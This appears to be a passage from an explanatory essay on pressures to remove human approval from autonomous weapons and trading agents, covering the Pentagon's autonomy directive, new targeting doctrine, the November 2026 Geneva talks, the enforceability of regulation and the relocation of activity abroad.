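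The requirement has large gaps. Semi-autonomous weapons generally don't need the senior review, and neither do supervised systems that defend a base or ship against attacks too fast for people to handle. The deputy defence secretary can waive the review for an urgent military need. The directive doesn't cover cyber tools, so ECHOTRIBBLE, the Army's proposed hacking agent, wouldn't need this review however little supervision it had.

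No review is publicly known to have stopped a weapon. This is only weak evidence that the reviews are lenient, because the Pentagon doesn't publish its decisions and a developer who expected a refusal might drop the idea or add a human approval step. A law passed in December 2024 requires the Pentagon to report to Congress every year on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys, though the public may never see the details.

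The reviewers also work for the department that wants the weapons. Under the 2023 directive, the under secretary for research and engineering is one of the three officials who approve a weapon before formal development. Emil Michael, who now holds that post, wants the rules on autonomy updated.

President Trump's June 2026 memorandum set an early September deadline for updating the directive. Associated Press' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports that the memorandum calls for faster adoption but also for AI that respects the chain of command. *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) lists assurance, meaning that AI systems should be reliable and controllable, among the memorandum's four pillars. The Pentagon didn't appear to have published an update by early December, so the 2023 version was apparently still in force.

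Other military guidance has already moved towards less human control. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a republished Bloomberg report, describes targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April without announcing it. The document predicts a change from systems in which a person initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It says the speed of future wars and rivals' progress in AI may require completely autonomous systems.

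The doctrine comes close to stating that rivalry leads to delegation, though it describes a possible future and doesn't authorise any particular weapon. It acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but doesn't supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets by itself.

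Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth has tried to make drones and defences against them easier to buy. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a November memo intended to reform slow approvals for weapons that shoot down drones. Vincent also obtained a memo that sets a target of having the planned Autonomous Warfare Command working by 1 October 2027 (*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). The command's approved mission includes building cheap uncrewed systems rapidly and "winning the cost exchange". According to the memo, Hegseth can delegate the powers he already has if Congress doesn't pass the necessary law. Faster purchasing needn't weaken the directive's reviews, but it will make any delay they cause more noticeable.

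### The Geneva talks

An international treaty could in principle restrain every state at once. The most recent attempt at one was made at a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement with 128 member states. The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, and talks ended early on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons.

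The members agreed to develop an international instrument over the next two years. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), a group of government experts will draft it and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a significant achievement after more than a decade of discussions, while the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity.

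About 100 countries wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons soon, but Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The convention works by consensus, so any one country can block a decision. Ukraine was among the countries that supported or were open to a binding protocol, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026). A country can want shared limits even while its army gains from self-steering drones, just as two trading firms can both prefer a rule that stops them from delegating.

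InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that some observers and former military officials want states to be ready to negotiate elsewhere, without needing consensus. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel landmines did this in 1997 and got a treaty, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. In 2025 Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice that they were leaving the treaty because of the threat from Russia. A treaty without the main military powers may still change what most countries consider acceptable, but members that border a hostile non-member can find it hard to keep.

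### One regulator or none

A market regulator can change the payoffs for every competitor at once. In the hypothetical contest between two trading firms, a firm gained at most $30 million by delegating. A $35 million fine for delegating would therefore lead both firms to keep approvals. Each would then earn $60 million instead of $40 million, so they might welcome the rule.

The fine works only if the regulator can find out who has delegated. Financial regulators can demand records, as the British one did for the London study of speed races, but no authority can demand a rival army's software. Even if inspectors could examine a weapon, its owner might later remove the human approval step with a software update. States could agree to keep tamper-proof records of who approved each strike and show them to investigators after a disputed attack, but an army may not want to reveal how it chooses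 targets. The Red Cross's proposed ban on weapons that directly target people might be easier to enforce after an attack, which leaves evidence of who was hit.

The EU's AI Act is enforceable, but it excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a government or a private company runs them. The exclusion exists because EU treaties leave national security to the member states. If a police force also uses a military system for ordinary law enforcement, the Act can apply to that use. The Act also adds little regulation of trading, because its list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring and some insurance pricing but not trading, which the EU's financial rules cover.

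The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is weaker still. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed with President Trump on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. An auditor might have pressed OpenAI to act on the warnings it received before the Hugging Face attack, but the accord doesn't change what a trading firm or an army gains by removing human approval.

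### Moving the activity elsewhere

Strict rules may simply move an activity to a place without them. In the 1980s Sweden taxed share trading through Swedish brokers, and by 1990 more than half of all trading in Swedish shares had moved to London. Sweden abolished the tax in 1991. If one exchange adopted batch auctions, firms that profit from sniping could move to its competitors.

A regulator can make a rule harder to avoid by attaching it to something that can't easily move. Britain taxes purchases of British companies' shares wherever the buyer is, and still has plenty of share trading. The US market access rule works similarly, because a firm that moves its computers abroad still has to reach an American exchange through a broker with the required checks. Batch auctions would probably need to apply to every exchange that trades the same shares.

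Moving abroad is also expensive for a firm that needs to be near an exchange or depends on local customers. But it is easier for an agent that trades cryptocurrencies on a foreign platform, where rules for stockbrokers may not apply.

States have the equivalent fear that restraint gives the advantage to a rival. A domestic rule can't prevent that, and a supplier's refusal may only send the government to another supplier. The best reply is that a state gains from some limits whatever its rivals do. An army that tests its weapons properly kills fewer of its own soldiers. Associated Press reports that Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US special operations forces, told a conference that people need confidence that AI will deliver violence "only where we intend it to be delivered". This argument supports careful testing better than it supports human approval of each shot, which may take too long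 when a missile is incoming.
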